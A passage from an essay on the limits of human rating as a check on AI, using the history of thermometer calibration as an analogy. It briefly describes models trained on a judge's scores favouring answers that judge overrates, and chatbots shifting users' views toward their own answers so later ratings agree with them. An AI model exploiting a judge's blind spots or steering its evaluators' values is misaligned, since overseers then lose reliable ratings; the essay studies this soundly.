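Williams and colleagues trained a ticket-booking chatbot. A rater who sees only the conversation can't tell whether the booking worked, so must give successful and failed bookings the same verdict. Spending longer on the transcript won't help. A second rater can tell the cases apart by checking the booking record, but may miss something else, such as a charge for the wrong amount. Finding that rater's limits takes a more discerning judge, who has limits too. Mahran concludes that this regress has "no privileged end point".

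The result is close to a truism and covers only part of the problem. Raters who like long answers can tell them from short ones but give length too much weight. With values, it may also be unclear whether there is any further distinction to see. Two people can know everything about a case and still disagree about whether kindness should outweigh candour.

People can usefully check each other's judgements even though each check may itself need checking. There is no final guarantee that the judgements are right, but a second rater can correct the first without being proven perfect. The process would be viciously circular if every new rater repeated the earlier raters' errors.

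### How thermometers became trustworthy

Scientists once faced a similar problem with temperature, which the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They couldn't check the first thermometers against the true temperature, because they had no other accurate way to measure it. At first they could only feel hot and cold, and that sense is unreliable. Lukewarm water feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water and warm to one that has been in cold. This sense gave scientists their first reason to trust simple instruments, but the instruments gave more consistent results, so scientists could then use them to correct it.

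Each improvement relied on assumptions that later work had to revise. Scientists treated the boiling point of water as fixed, but it can vary even at constant air pressure. To mark the middle of the scale, someone could mix equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees and call the result 50. This assumes that water needs as much heat to warm from 0 to 50 as from 50 to 100, which isn't exactly true, and nobody could check it without a thermometer. In pottery kilns, where ordinary thermometers broke, scientists tried several new methods and trusted those that agreed.

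*The Problem of Coordination and the Pursuit of Structural Constraints in Psychology* concludes from this history that observation alone can't determine how a hidden quantity relates to the readings that are supposed to measure it, so researchers also need assumptions. Psychologists face the same problem when they infer a state of mind from a score, and so do developers when they infer people's values from their ratings.

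The comparison is encouraging up to a point, because developers can check raters' first impressions against expert reviews, deliberation and later outcomes, much as people can check their sense of touch against a thermometer. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings given after a purchase revealed errors in ratings given before it. Agreement between very different methods is better evidence than agreement between two groups of similar raters, who may share the same errors.

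But temperature turned out to be a single quantity that explains why ice melts and gases expand, and value may not be a single quantity. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that some human values may have no common scale. If so, two good methods could rank an honest reply and a kind one differently without either being wrong, and further correction would not make them agree.

Training creates a greater difference from measuring a kiln, because it changes the thing being measured. A developer who trains a model on a judge's scores selects the answers that this judge overrates. Methods that agree about one model may then disagree about another, as immediate ratings and the value of purchases did in the shopping experiment. Developers would therefore have to compare their methods again after each round of training, and keep at least one method out of the training.

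AI can also change the views of the people evaluating it. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six AI models. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, and about 44% of these participants said the conversation had changed their views. On average, opinions tended to move in the same direction as they had in the polls, which is somewhat reassuring. Unlike the deliberative polls, however, the conversations with AI did not narrow the gap between Democrats and Republicans.

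If a widely used chatbot shifts its users' values towards its own answers, it changes the standard they judge it by, and their later ratings will agree with it more. Comparing those ratings with the views of people who have deliberated without the chatbot could reveal the shift. Hewitt and colleagues advise against using their benchmark as a training target, because a model could match the results of deliberation while changing people's minds in a very different way.
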